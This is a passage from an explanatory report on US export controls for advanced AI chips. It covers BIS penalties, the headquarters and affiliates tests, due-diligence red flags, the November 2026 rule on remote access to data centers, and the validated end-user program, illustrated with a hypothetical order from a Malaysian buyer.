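BIS's *Penalties* page gives a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The administrative maximum, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also bar a company from exporting. For machines this expensive, twice the transaction value is the greater amount. If the seller in the invented order charges $3 million a system, the maximum on the $24 million contract is $48 million. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 enforcement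 agenda takes shape* (2026) reports that the roughly $252 million Applied Materials agreed to pay in February 2026 reflected the maximum of twice the transaction value.

Criminal penalties require a willful violation, but the civil provision, in PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, doesn't mention willfulness. An honest mistake is a better defense under some rules than others. The November 2026 control on remote access applies only if the seller has knowledge, but BIS states the headquarters test without mentioning knowledge. A seller deceived about a buyer's parent company has therefore probably still violated the headquarters rule, and good records of its checks would be its best argument for leniency.

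### Names and owners

The US government combines its main lists of restricted parties in one searchable Consolidated Screening List. It includes the Entity List, which is BIS's list of companies that need a license for many items, and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and firms. A search takes minutes, but it finds a buyer only if the buyer is already listed under a name the seller has, so someone who sets up a new company to buy chips will pass.

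Under the Know Your Customer guidance, a seller should be suspicious if a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of an Entity List company, particularly if the seller used to supply that company with much the same item. So it makes sense to screen the directors, the delivery agent and the addresses as well as the buyer's name. Searching for names in their original script also helps, because unrelated Chinese companies can have the same name in Roman letters.

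To trace ownership, the seller gets the buyer's shareholder register, then the register of each company listed in it, and so on until it reaches a company that no other company controls. It then has to find out where that company is headquartered, which may not be where it is registered. Several of China's largest internet companies, for example, have a parent registered in the Cayman Islands. A genuine Cayman certificate would not show that the head office is in Shenzhen, so the seller also needs a document such as an annual report that shows where the executives work. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to also look for the ultimate beneficial owners, the people who finally own or control the business.

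Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau as part of complying with the remote-access control. The seller now has to identify a Chinese investor with a 10 percent stake in the buyer and consider what influence it has, even though that stake doesn't change where the buyer is headquartered.

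### The dispute over the headquarters test

For about a year, sellers were unsure whether the headquarters test was still in force. BIS had introduced it in November 2023 as a control on end users. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the part that covers the ".a" items (3A090.a chips and the systems containing them) into its worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements but left the rule's text in place.

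On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that nothing now kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS replied two days later, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) calls a rare weekend release. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) maintained that the test had applied all along, anywhere outside the United States. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that complete systems containing ".a" chips were included.

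Some Chinese companies had already acted on the other reading of the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese AI firms bought chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. One unnamed source guessed that they bought hundreds of thousands of chips, which is weak evidence for such a large figure. The purchases themselves seem plausible, since even US officials disagreed about the rule. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, describes an argument inside the administration over whether its own policy had opened a gap.

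BIS probably has the better legal argument. It had suspended only the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and the headquarters test had existed for more than a year before that rule moved it. Under the other reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would, oddly, have needed a license for a weaker 3A090.b chip but not for a 3A090.a chip, because only the ".a" provisions had moved. On the day BIS announced the non-enforcement policy, it also told sellers to treat an unknown ultimate parent as a red flag.

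Still, BIS was largely to blame for the confusion. Its guidance that day told sellers to warn customers about licenses for shipments to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, but did not say that shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere also needed one. BIS took a year to clear this up. Baker McKenzie (2026) adds in a Japanese-language client alert that the clarification came just after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notices its non-enforcement policy required. That procedural fault did not affect the older license requirement.

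The November 2026 rule restated the headquarters test as existing law, so the dispute now concerns past shipments. The May guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using, storing and servicing the systems they already have until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as covering data centers that may have received systems without a valid license, but Baker McKenzie points out that BIS has not defined "bona fide operators".

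The permission is written for operators and doesn't mention their suppliers. The Know Your Customer guidance treats a repair or upgrade request from one of these data centers as a red flag when the owner probably never had a required license, so the maker should ask for the license history before it sends an engineer. If a maker finds that it sold a system without a required license itself, Crowell & Moring suggests considering a voluntary disclosure to BIS, which can reduce the penalty.

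### Listed owners and the suspended affiliates rule

The headquarters test covers every company with a parent in a D:5 country, whether or not the parent has done anything wrong. The Entity List names particular companies, and its restrictions did not automatically apply to their legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS's affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50 percent or more.

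The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the truce, so the rule's future may depend more on trade talks than on chips. The suspension also covers a related requirement. If a seller knows that a foreign party has a listed owner, it must determine what percentage that owner holds or, if it can't, get any license the owner's listing requires.

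The table compares the two tests for a buyer in Germany that wants a system with a 3A090.a chip and is not itself on a list.

| Who owns the buyer | License needed under the headquarters test? | License needed under the affiliates rule, if it returns? |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Chinese company, 100% | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company on the Entity List, 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Two Chinese companies on the Entity List, 30% and 25%; German investors, 45% | Unclear, since neither is obviously the parent | Yes, because the stakes add up to 55% |
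| A company on the Entity List with its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, 60% | No | Yes |
| A Chinese company on the Entity List, 20%; a German company, 80% | No | No, but the seller has to establish the percentage |

The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for advanced accelerators than for most products, because the headquarters test already covers the ordinary case of a Chinese parent with a foreign subsidiary. That test leaves gaps for split ownership and for listed companies based elsewhere. The affiliates rule would also cover less sensitive goods, such as power supplies and spare parts, that the headquarters test doesn't. A seller signing a contract in December 2026 for spring delivery should check the buyer under both tests, since the rule could be back in force before the system ships.

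### The red flags for advanced chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS added a list of 11 red flags specifically for AI hardware in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The table summarizes them and compares a company that sells and installs large specialized systems with one that sells accelerator cards through distributors. The comparison is a judgment about how the two businesses work.

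| Red flag | For a maker that installs its own systems |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Harder, if the maker has few sales records from then |
| The customer received some before October 2022 and many more afterward | Harder, for the same reason |
| The only address is residential, and the order is too big for personal use | Rarely relevant, since a large system won't fit in a home |
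| The company has little online presence, or its website differs between languages | No different |
| The installation address is unknown, or the seller can't establish the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | Easier for the address, no different for the headquarters |
| The recipient is a business, such as a freight forwarder, that wouldn't need many chips | Easier |
| The address matches or resembles that of a listed party | No different |
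| The end user's address is really a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Easier |
| The purchaser is in a country that requires a license | No different |
| The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Much easier |
| A customer that rents out computing power can't confirm that its users don't have headquarters in China | No different; the next section covers this |

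Comparing a buyer's orders before and after October 2022, when BIS first restricted advanced chips, made sense for Nvidia. A Singapore trading company that had never bought such chips and suddenly wanted thousands was probably a front. But the comparison becomes less useful each year. Many genuine AI companies and data center operators did not exist in 2022, so they all trigger this warning sign, and a sign that most customers trigger doesn't help a seller choose between them. A maker that shipped its first system in 2023 also has no earlier sales records to check. It could ask for invoices from the buyer's earlier suppliers, but a dishonest buyer can forge those.

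BIS also lists seven steps for new customers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a group of close US partners that doesn't include Malaysia. The seller should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether the order fits its line of business. It should tell the customer which destinations require a license and obtain a signed end-user certification. It should get a written statement from the data center confirming that the end user has permission to operate there and that the building can run the hardware. It should give extra attention to any data center that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips. BIS calls it a "best practice" to verify the data center's statement through a site visit or an independent auditor.

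The 10-megawatt cutoff now looks too high. Reaching the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP takes about 760 H200s. These would fill 95 eight-chip servers, each drawing up to 10.2 kilowatts, for a total of roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. By the dense estimate, about 48 of Cerebras's CS-3s would reach the same threshold at roughly 1.1 megawatts. A seller that closely checks only sites of 10 megawatts or more would miss many data centers that reach the newer rule's threshold.

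The certification, also called an end-use statement, is the buyer's written commitment. BIS suggests that the form name the customer and the end user, the headquarters of each and of its ultimate parent, and the addresses for delivery and installation. The customer should say whether it will use the items itself, hold them in stock, resell them to a named company or rent out access. It should also promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same terms on to anyone who receives the items later. The signer dates the form and gives a name, title and telephone number. The seller then checks the form for mistakes, such as a telephone number from the wrong country. A refusal to answer can also be a red flag.

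The form gives the seller specific claims to compare with other evidence and makes it harder for the buyer to say later that it misunderstood, but it cannot show that the claims are true.

### Does a system maker really know more?

BIS guidance gives some support to the argument that a maker that installs its systems learns more about the site than a distributor does. One standard red flag is a customer that declines routine installation, training or maintenance. Another is an order whose ultimate user is uncertain even though the supplier would ordinarily customize or install the item. BIS lists advanced computing items and supercomputers as products whose supplier would typically know the ultimate user. So BIS already expects such a seller to know where its machines are going, and a system maker that doesn't know is in a worse legal position than a distributor of cards.

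Specialized systems probably also involve more technical contact before the sale. A buyer of GPUs can run widely used software without speaking to the manufacturer, but software for a less common processor often needs adapting, so the maker's engineers may talk to the people who will use the system. A front company would then need engineers who can discuss the models they want to run. These conversations would quickly reveal a buyer who is unfamiliar with the product's performance but wants it anyway, which is on BIS's standard list of red flags.

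How much the maker learns about the site, though, again depends more on the sales route than on the chip design. A liquid-cooled rack of GPUs takes just as much planning as a rack of inference chips, and the maker may learn hardly anything if a partner handles installation.

Verifying the site also doesn't identify the user. A power check is good at exposing an office that claims to be a data center, but it can't reveal a hidden customer at a real data center or help when the seller's own staff are part of the scheme. BIS (2026) describes the indictment of three executives of Super Micro, which builds complete servers, as part of the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, involving billions of dollars' worth of goods. The evidence suggests that makers that install their own systems can rule out some false buyers that a distributor would miss, but it doesn't show that they catch more of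 them in practice.

Learning more about a customer also increases the maker's legal risk. If an installer notices that the racks carry another company's labels, the maker may be deemed to know it too. A cautious lawyer might conclude that leaving installation to someone else is safer. The ban on self-blinding is meant for this situation, but it would be hard to prove that a company outsourced installation to avoid learning things rather than to save money.

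### The invented order

Suppose each of the eight systems the Malaysian company wants draws 185 kilowatts, about as much as eight CS-3s. The site then needs roughly 1.5 megawatts for the computers, plus more for cooling. Malaysia is outside Country Group A:1, so BIS's extra steps apply in full. The seller would want at least these documents.

| Document | Where it comes from | Answer that stops the sale, at least for now |
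|---|---|---|
| Company registration and business license | The buyer, checked against Malaysia's public register | The company was formed last month, or it is in an unrelated business |
| Ownership chart with a shareholder register for each level | The buyer, checked against registers and annual reports | The buyer won't name an owner, or the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
| Screening results for companies, directors and addresses | The seller | A match with a listed party that the seller can't rule out |
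| Signed end-use statement | The buyer | The buyer will resell the systems to a customer it won't name |
| Statement on power, cooling and the right to operate | The data center, with the electricity contract | The site has 300 kilowatts available |
| Site survey | The seller's engineers | The address is a warehouse |
| Export license | BIS | BIS refuses, or sets conditions the buyer won't accept |

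Not all of these answers permanently rule out the sale. A recent registration may have an innocent explanation, such as a joint venture between two established companies. A Chinese ultimate parent doesn't by itself make the sale illegal, but the license application has to disclose it, and BIS would be much less likely to approve the application. If the buyer claimed to be Malaysian-owned and the seller found the Chinese parent on its own, the seller should probably refuse the sale, because it can no longer rely on anything else the buyer has said.

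A well-prepared front company would give none of these answers. For example, a Chinese AI company that wants the systems might pay a Malaysian businessman to hold its shares in a Malaysian company. The Malaysian company dates from 2021, has a small hosting business, and owns a real building with 3 megawatts of power. Its end-use statement describes language models for Southeast Asian customers, and it has hired engineers who can discuss them. The registers name the businessman as the only owner, and he is not on any list. The documents are all consistent with each other, and most are genuine.

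The seller's best chance of catching this is to look for facts the buyer didn't choose to present. A small hosting business has to get $24 million from somewhere, so the seller can ask for audited accounts and the source of the money. It can also check whether the person negotiating the technical terms works for the buyer, and who will have the support accounts. A large prepayment from a company nobody has mentioned is a red flag that the seller has to ask about. But a patient buyer can arrange a bank loan and a local support team. The seller then has no red flag, and under the guidance it may accept a false story.

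A sale to Malaysia needs a license, so BIS also checks this order. It can compare the application with intelligence and with other sellers' applications, neither of which the seller can see. That depends on BIS having enough time and staff, and on the seller being able to get advice when a case is unclear. Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which probably hurts a new maker with a small compliance team more than it hurts Nvidia. If the same buyer gave the same account of a site in Germany, the sale would apparently need no license, and the government might not review it before the systems shipped.

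## Checking the customers of a buyer that rents out computing power

A buyer can pass every check on its own identity and still let someone else use the systems. The Malaysian company in the hypothetical order plans to rent out part of its capacity. If it rents to a Chinese AI company, that company can use machines that the seller would have needed a license to ship to it. Until recently, a genuine data center could arrange this openly, without hiding its real owner as a front company must, because US export rules hardly covered rented computing power.

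### Why renting was not exporting

The position goes back to an advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a company's questions about cloud computing. BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit any product, software or technology to the user, so the service itself falls outside the EAR. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Under the opinion, though, a provider that sends the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions is exporting them, and a US provider may not knowingly support certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even through a service.

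BIS also had to consider an existing license exception that let exporters ship computers abroad only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. The company argued that cloud software sends each job to whichever machines are free, so nobody could tell which customer had used which computer. BIS agreed that the restriction did not apply to such pooled systems. Controls on remote use therefore predate the AI boom, but BIS had no workable way to apply them to a pool of machines.

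The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, even when the customer is a foreign government.

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, used the gap on a large scale. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that the chips were in a Norwegian data center of Nscale, a British cloud company. The nominal customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which supplied 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue. By Nvidia's dense ratings, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 2,000 of them have a combined TPP of about 72 million. If Spring had tried to buy the chips, it would have needed a license under the headquarters test, and BIS's policy was to presume denial.

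### What section 744.24 controls

The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. The license requirement applies to the hardware when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Under the EAR, a change of end use or end user can count as a transfer even if the hardware doesn't move. A data center that has used its machines for its own work and then rents them to a Chinese company can therefore need a license.

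This interpretation seems to leave out machines in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the targets as "overseas data centers", and a chip that stays in the country is neither exported nor transferred abroad. A Chinese company that rents time on a Cerebras system in California apparently still falls under the 2009 opinion. This omission is considerable because Cerebras keeps most of its own equipment in the United States.

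For machines abroad, a license is necessary when all of these conditions hold:

- The item is an advanced chip, a system containing one, or related software or technology.
- The person exporting, re-exporting or transferring it has knowledge, at the time of that transaction, of how the data center will use it.
- The data center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly.
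- That power is for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.

The word "indirectly" extends the inquiry to at least one more customer. For example, the Malaysian company might rent machines to a firm in Singapore that then rents them to a company in Shanghai. The control also covers computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company, which seems to include a Malaysian operator training a model on a Chinese client's behalf.

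Foreign-made products normally fall outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small (*de minimis*) share of their value. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption isn't available here. A foreign company that builds US accelerators into a much larger installation can't avoid the EAR by arguing that the accelerators are a minor part of it.

An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS does not think they pose the same security threat. The exception could help ByteDance a great deal, since TikTok depends on such a system, but the same GPUs that rank videos can also train language models. An operator relying on the exception therefore needs some evidence of what the tenant runs, and the seller mostly has to accept the operator's account. A maker of specialized accelerators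 may be slightly better placed to check the claim. Recommender systems tend to use enormous lookup tables, which fit badly on a chip with as little memory as Groq's first one, so the seller of such a chip has reason to ask more questions of a buyer that claims this use.

When section 744.24 requires a license, BIS reviews the application case by case. ByteDance's subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it wants to own advanced chips in Norway, gets case-by-case review if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP of them, and needs no permission if it rents less. It makes some sense to treat renting more leniently, since an operator can still cut off a tenant, though the result is odd.

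### What the threshold measures

At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. A tenant that used 40 percent of this, a fairly ordinary rate for training, would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is just under 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. So a Chinese company could stay under the US threshold and still train a substantial model, though slowly by the leading developers' standards.

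TPP measures speed, so a TPP threshold doesn't limit the total amount of computation a customer can rent. The threshold applies only above 12,000,000 TPP, and six of the eight systems in the invented order together provide exactly that amount. Renting those six to a Chinese company for a year would provide nine times as much computation as renting it all eight for a month, yet only the one-month rental would exceed the threshold.

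For specialized accelerators, the result also depends on which performance figure the operator uses. If it rents 20 Cerebras CS-3s to a Chinese company, they provide 40,000,000 TPP by the advertised figure, more than three times the threshold, but about 5,000,000 by the dense estimate, which is below it. An operator that relied on the advertised figure would probably apply for a license it doesn't need.

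A customer's access is also hard to measure when customers share machines. When a tenant reserves whole systems, the operator can count them. But many makers of inference hardware instead sell answers from a model, and run requests from hundreds of customers on the same machines. If a Chinese customer's requests can reach all eight systems but take up half their time on average, its access could be counted as 16,000,000 TPP or 8,000,000. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for industry comments.

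### Who needs the license at each stage

The duty moves from the seller to the operator once the hardware changes hands.

| Situation | Who needs a license under section 744.24 |
|---|---|
| The seller knows before shipping that the data center will go over the threshold for D:5 or Macau companies | The seller, as exporter |
| A distributor abroad knows this and ships the system on to another country | The distributor, as re-exporter |
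| The data center starts below the threshold and later takes on tenants that push it over | Its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer |
| The data center was already over the threshold before the rule came out | The data center, within 90 days of November 19, 2026 |
| The data center stays at or below the threshold | Nobody, though other export rules may still apply |

When a machine's use changes, whoever has it must get any license the new use requires, even if that company took no part in the original sale. A Malaysian operator that buys a used system from a bankrupt competitor needs a license to serve a large Chinese tenant, just as the first owner would have. Many such companies have never dealt with BIS. The Commerce Department is addressing this partly by putting pressure on governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions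 or new license requirements for chips.

Operators of existing services must obtain the license by February 17, 2027, so an application still pending at BIS apparently won't be enough. Nscale would need a license if it still supplies ByteDance at the reported scale and the exception for recommender systems doesn't cover the work.

### What the seller can know about future tenants

In the hypothetical order, the Malaysian company has bought eight systems of 2,000,000 TPP each. The table shows what happens if it rents some of them to a company with a Chinese parent.

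| Systems rented | Computing power provided | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Five, at one site | 10,000,000 TPP | No |
| Six, at one site | 12,000,000 TPP | No |
| Seven, at one site | 14,000,000 TPP | Yes |
| Seven, as four and three at linked sites | 14,000,000 TPP | Yes |
| Seven, as four and three at unlinked sites | 8,000,000 and 6,000,000 TPP | Apparently not |

The seller needs a license in every row because the systems are going to Malaysia. BIS will see the application and can ask about tenants or set conditions. If the site were in Germany, section 744.24 would be the only one of these controls that could apply, and whether it did would depend entirely on what the seller knew.

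Suppose the buyer says it will rent five systems to a company with a Chinese parent and use the other three itself. On those facts the German sale needs no license. But if the draft lease gives the tenant an option on two more systems, and the tenant has told the seller's engineers that it expects to use them, the seller may be aware of a high probability that the total will reach 14,000,000 TPP. The seller should then get legal advice, and probably a license, before shipping.

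More often the buyer won't have signed any tenants. Data center companies order hardware months ahead, and a general plan to rent out capacity doesn't make a large Chinese tenant highly probable. The seller has to look for evidence that does. BIS's May 2025 guidance already made it a red flag if a company renting out computing power could not confirm that its users did not have headquarters in China. The November rule adds that chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. For a buyer like this one, a sensible seller would ask for:

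- the current and expected tenants, with each one's ultimate parent and the number of systems it will use;
- any letters of intent, prepayments or loans from future tenants;
- the buyer's other data centers and the network links between them;
- the lease terms on subletting and on expanding a tenant's share.

A tenant's name alone may not reveal who owns it. Nscale's filings for a US share offering did not directly mention ByteDance, according to Morales, and a supporting document described Spring, a Singapore company, only as a significant customer. A chip seller with that document would have had to trace Spring's owners just as it traced the buyer's. Spring's 73 percent share of revenue was a good reason to do so, since a seller that can't investigate every tenant can at least investigate the largest.

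If the operator honestly expects to rent out five systems and adds two more for the same tenant a year later, the original sale was lawful. The operator needs the license, and the seller may never hear of the change. But anything the seller does learn matters for its next transaction. If the tenant's engineers have been calling the support line, the seller can't ignore that when deciding whether to ship two more systems. Some updates could need a license too, since the rule also covers related software and technology.

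### Splitting capacity between sites

Section 744.24 adds up the power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Malaysian company runs four systems in Johor and four in Kuala Lumpur as one cloud, the power of all eight counts together. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

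Separating machines across sites is a real obstacle for training, where they constantly exchange results and work best side by side, but much less of one for inference. A tenant can put a copy of its model at each site and use its own software to send each user's request to whichever copy is free, with no link between the operator's buildings. Systems designed mainly for inference would therefore lose least from being separated. Before relying on the split, an operator should ask BIS whether the tenant's software would itself make the sites "linked".

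A tenant can also split its demand between operators. If it rents 10,000,000 TPP from each of two unrelated companies, neither lease exceeds the threshold, and a seller that supplied one company cannot see the other's lease. BIS could notice the pattern in Malaysia, where both companies' purchases would need licenses, but it might not see either purchase in Germany.

### A limit set by the seller

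Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia set its own limit on its customers' business with Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* relays a *Financial Times* report that the limit was 49 percent of an operator's business. Nvidia's sales and regional staff told customers about it, apparently without a formal document.

Nvidia's limit is a percentage of revenue, so it rises with the operator's size, unlike the fixed threshold in section 744.24. If revenue is proportional to capacity, an operator with the eight hypothetical systems could rent only three of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, against six under section 744.24. An operator with 100,000,000 TPP could rent out 49,000,000, about four times the federal threshold. Nvidia's limit is stricter for operators below roughly 24,500,000 TPP and looser for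 those above it. The advantage of Nvidia's limit is that an accountant can check it from the operator's books.

Foreign cloud providers were unhappy. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business". *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that after the rule came out, Nvidia went further and warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

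A seller can control whom its buyers serve through contracts or sales policy, without waiting for a law. But Nvidia can do this because operators badly want its chips. Cerebras, which got 86 percent of its 2025 revenue from two related customers, would have had much less power to do so. A smaller maker that set such limits alone might lose the order, which is the best argument for putting the same duty on every seller.

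### The January 2026 model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tried a more demanding approach for a narrower group of sales, those of H200-class chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for case-by-case review, some of which concern people who will use the chips remotely.

The recipient must run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from getting remote access. In its application, the exporter must describe those procedures and the recipient's physical security, and stipulate that the facility will manage and limit the computing power it rents out, including for training and inference. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote end users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia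 or Venezuela. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications. If an application lacks the certifications or a commitment to supply them before export, the presumption of denial still applies.

| | January 2026 rule | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips go | China or Macau | Data centers abroad, in any country |
| When the seller must deal with remote users | In every application for case-by-case review | When it screens the buyer; it needs a license only if it knows the use will exceed the threshold |
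| Smallest use that counts | No minimum stated for the list | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Who screens the tenants | The recipient, under procedures the exporter describes to BIS | The operator, with the exporter also checking its own customer |
| What BIS receives | Names of users and the recipient's procedures | An application, if someone decides a license is necessary |

The January rule requires more of the seller, because an exporter that knows nothing about a data center's remote users can't complete the application. Under section 744.24, the same exporter needs no license as long as it has not avoided finding out. For the invented order, the January conditions would require the seller to report even a Chinese tenant renting a single system.

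For a data center in China, the list of Chinese remote users may include nearly all its customers. An obvious weakness is that the list goes out of date soon after BIS receives it, because a cloud company's customers change constantly. After that, the control depends on how well the recipient screens new users, and the recipient earns money by accepting them. The exporter has described procedures that it does not run and may not be able to observe.

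### Objections to the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters test. It reasons that if a Chinese company needs a license to own advanced chips in Norway, it should not be able to get the same computing power there over a network. BIS is concerned that large amounts of computing power can be used to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), likewise presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on shipments.

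The argument is persuasive as policy but weaker as an account of the law before the rule. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions to build such businesses have a fair complaint. The deadline for existing services raises the same problem, because if the machines stay where they are and keep serving the same tenant, it is hard to say what new export or transfer the license would authorize. This may be why BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions", which it can impose by refusing to let them have more chips.

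Another complaint concerns who wrote the rule. In its press release, BIS attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". That doesn't make the rule wrong, but sellers may wait longer for answers if others drafted the text, because BIS staff will have to explain terms such as "linked data centers" and decide on the applications.

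China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Operators with Chinese tenants could then face pressure from both the U.S. and Chinese governments.

Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, which leaves it 29 days to make any changes before existing services need licenses.

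## Approving buyers in advance

If BIS licenses the Malaysian order, it and the seller will have to repeat much of the work when the buyer wants eight more systems. With advance approval, the government instead investigates a buyer once, publishes its name, and lets sellers ship certain items to it under set conditions. The seller still has to make some checks, but it no longer has to judge the buyer entirely on documents the buyer supplied.

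### How the validated end-user program works

The main US version is the validated end-user (VEU) program, which BIS started for China in 2007 and later extended to India. A company applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, and the End-User Review Committee decides. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. According to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the committee considers the level of technology involved, the applicant's own customers and its plans for complying with the rules. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a company, but a majority can remove one.

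BIS then sends the company a letter that states which items it may receive and on what conditions. It also adds the company to a public list in the EAR. The list gives each company's name, its approval date, and the facilities and items the approval covers (Federal Register, 2025). A company with three factories may therefore have approval for only one.

Before the first shipment, the seller has to get the buyer's certification of the end use and its compliance with the program. The seller also has to confirm that the product and delivery address are on the list, and keep the records. A seller that knows the approved company will pass the hardware to someone else can't rely on the listing, because sending it to a third party abroad requires a separate authorization. The seller still has to consider red flags, since someone who doesn't work for the approved buyer could place an order in its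 name.

### The data center version of October 2024

In October 2024, BIS opened the program to data centers in countries where advanced AI chips need a license, except D:5 countries. An approved data center could receive nearly everything it needed, including complete AI systems, without a license. The main exclusions were military items and items controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

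The application described in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) covers far more information than a seller could normally get from a customer. The table lists this information alongside the duties that could follow approval. BIS intended to adjust the conditions to each site, so some in the last column are examples.

| Subject | What the applicant has to describe | What can follow after approval |
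|---|---|---|
| Security | Guarding, monitoring, cybersecurity, network design and service providers | A commitment to keep specific physical and digital protections |
| Personnel | How it vets staff and controls their access | A ban on access for anyone working for a company on the Entity List or for other entities of concern |
| Customers | Current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevent it | A list of current customers every six months, with a cap on computing power for entities or countries of concern |
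| Use | How much computing power each purpose requires | A report every six months on how the data center is using its capacity |
| Hardware | How it keeps banned technology and vendors out of its supply chain | An inventory every six months, with the date each item arrived and who received it |
| Inspection | Agreement to on-site reviews by US officials | Visits and checks of records |

The applicant must also disclose any dealings with companies on US restricted-party lists. Its national government may have to give assurances that the technology will be used safely, and BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. A large operator in Abu Dhabi can arrange this government support more easily than a hosting company with one building in Johor.

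The six-monthly customer list would stay more current than the one-time list BIS gets under the January 2026 rule on sales to China. It would also show BIS how much a Chinese company rents in total when it uses two approved operators at once.

But the seller doesn't receive these reports. It gets the buyer's certification and can read the public list. A maker that relies on the approval could know less about its customer than one that has to fill in a license application, although the government would know more. Even within its own country, the approved company can transfer systems only between its own approved sites, so a maker that gets a service call from a different address needs to ask about it.

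No data center is known to have received this status. An approval would probably have been noticed, because BIS would have added the operator's name and location to the EAR. The program also had little time to work in its original form, because BIS rewrote it three and a half months later.

### The diffusion rule's numbers

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, split data center approvals into two types. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes "universal" VEUs as companies from the United States and certain partner countries that could build almost anywhere under a single authorization. "National" VEUs could come from any country without a US arms embargo, but their approval covered only specified locations.

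Universal status came with limits on where a company could put its computing power, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* states as shares of everything the company owned:

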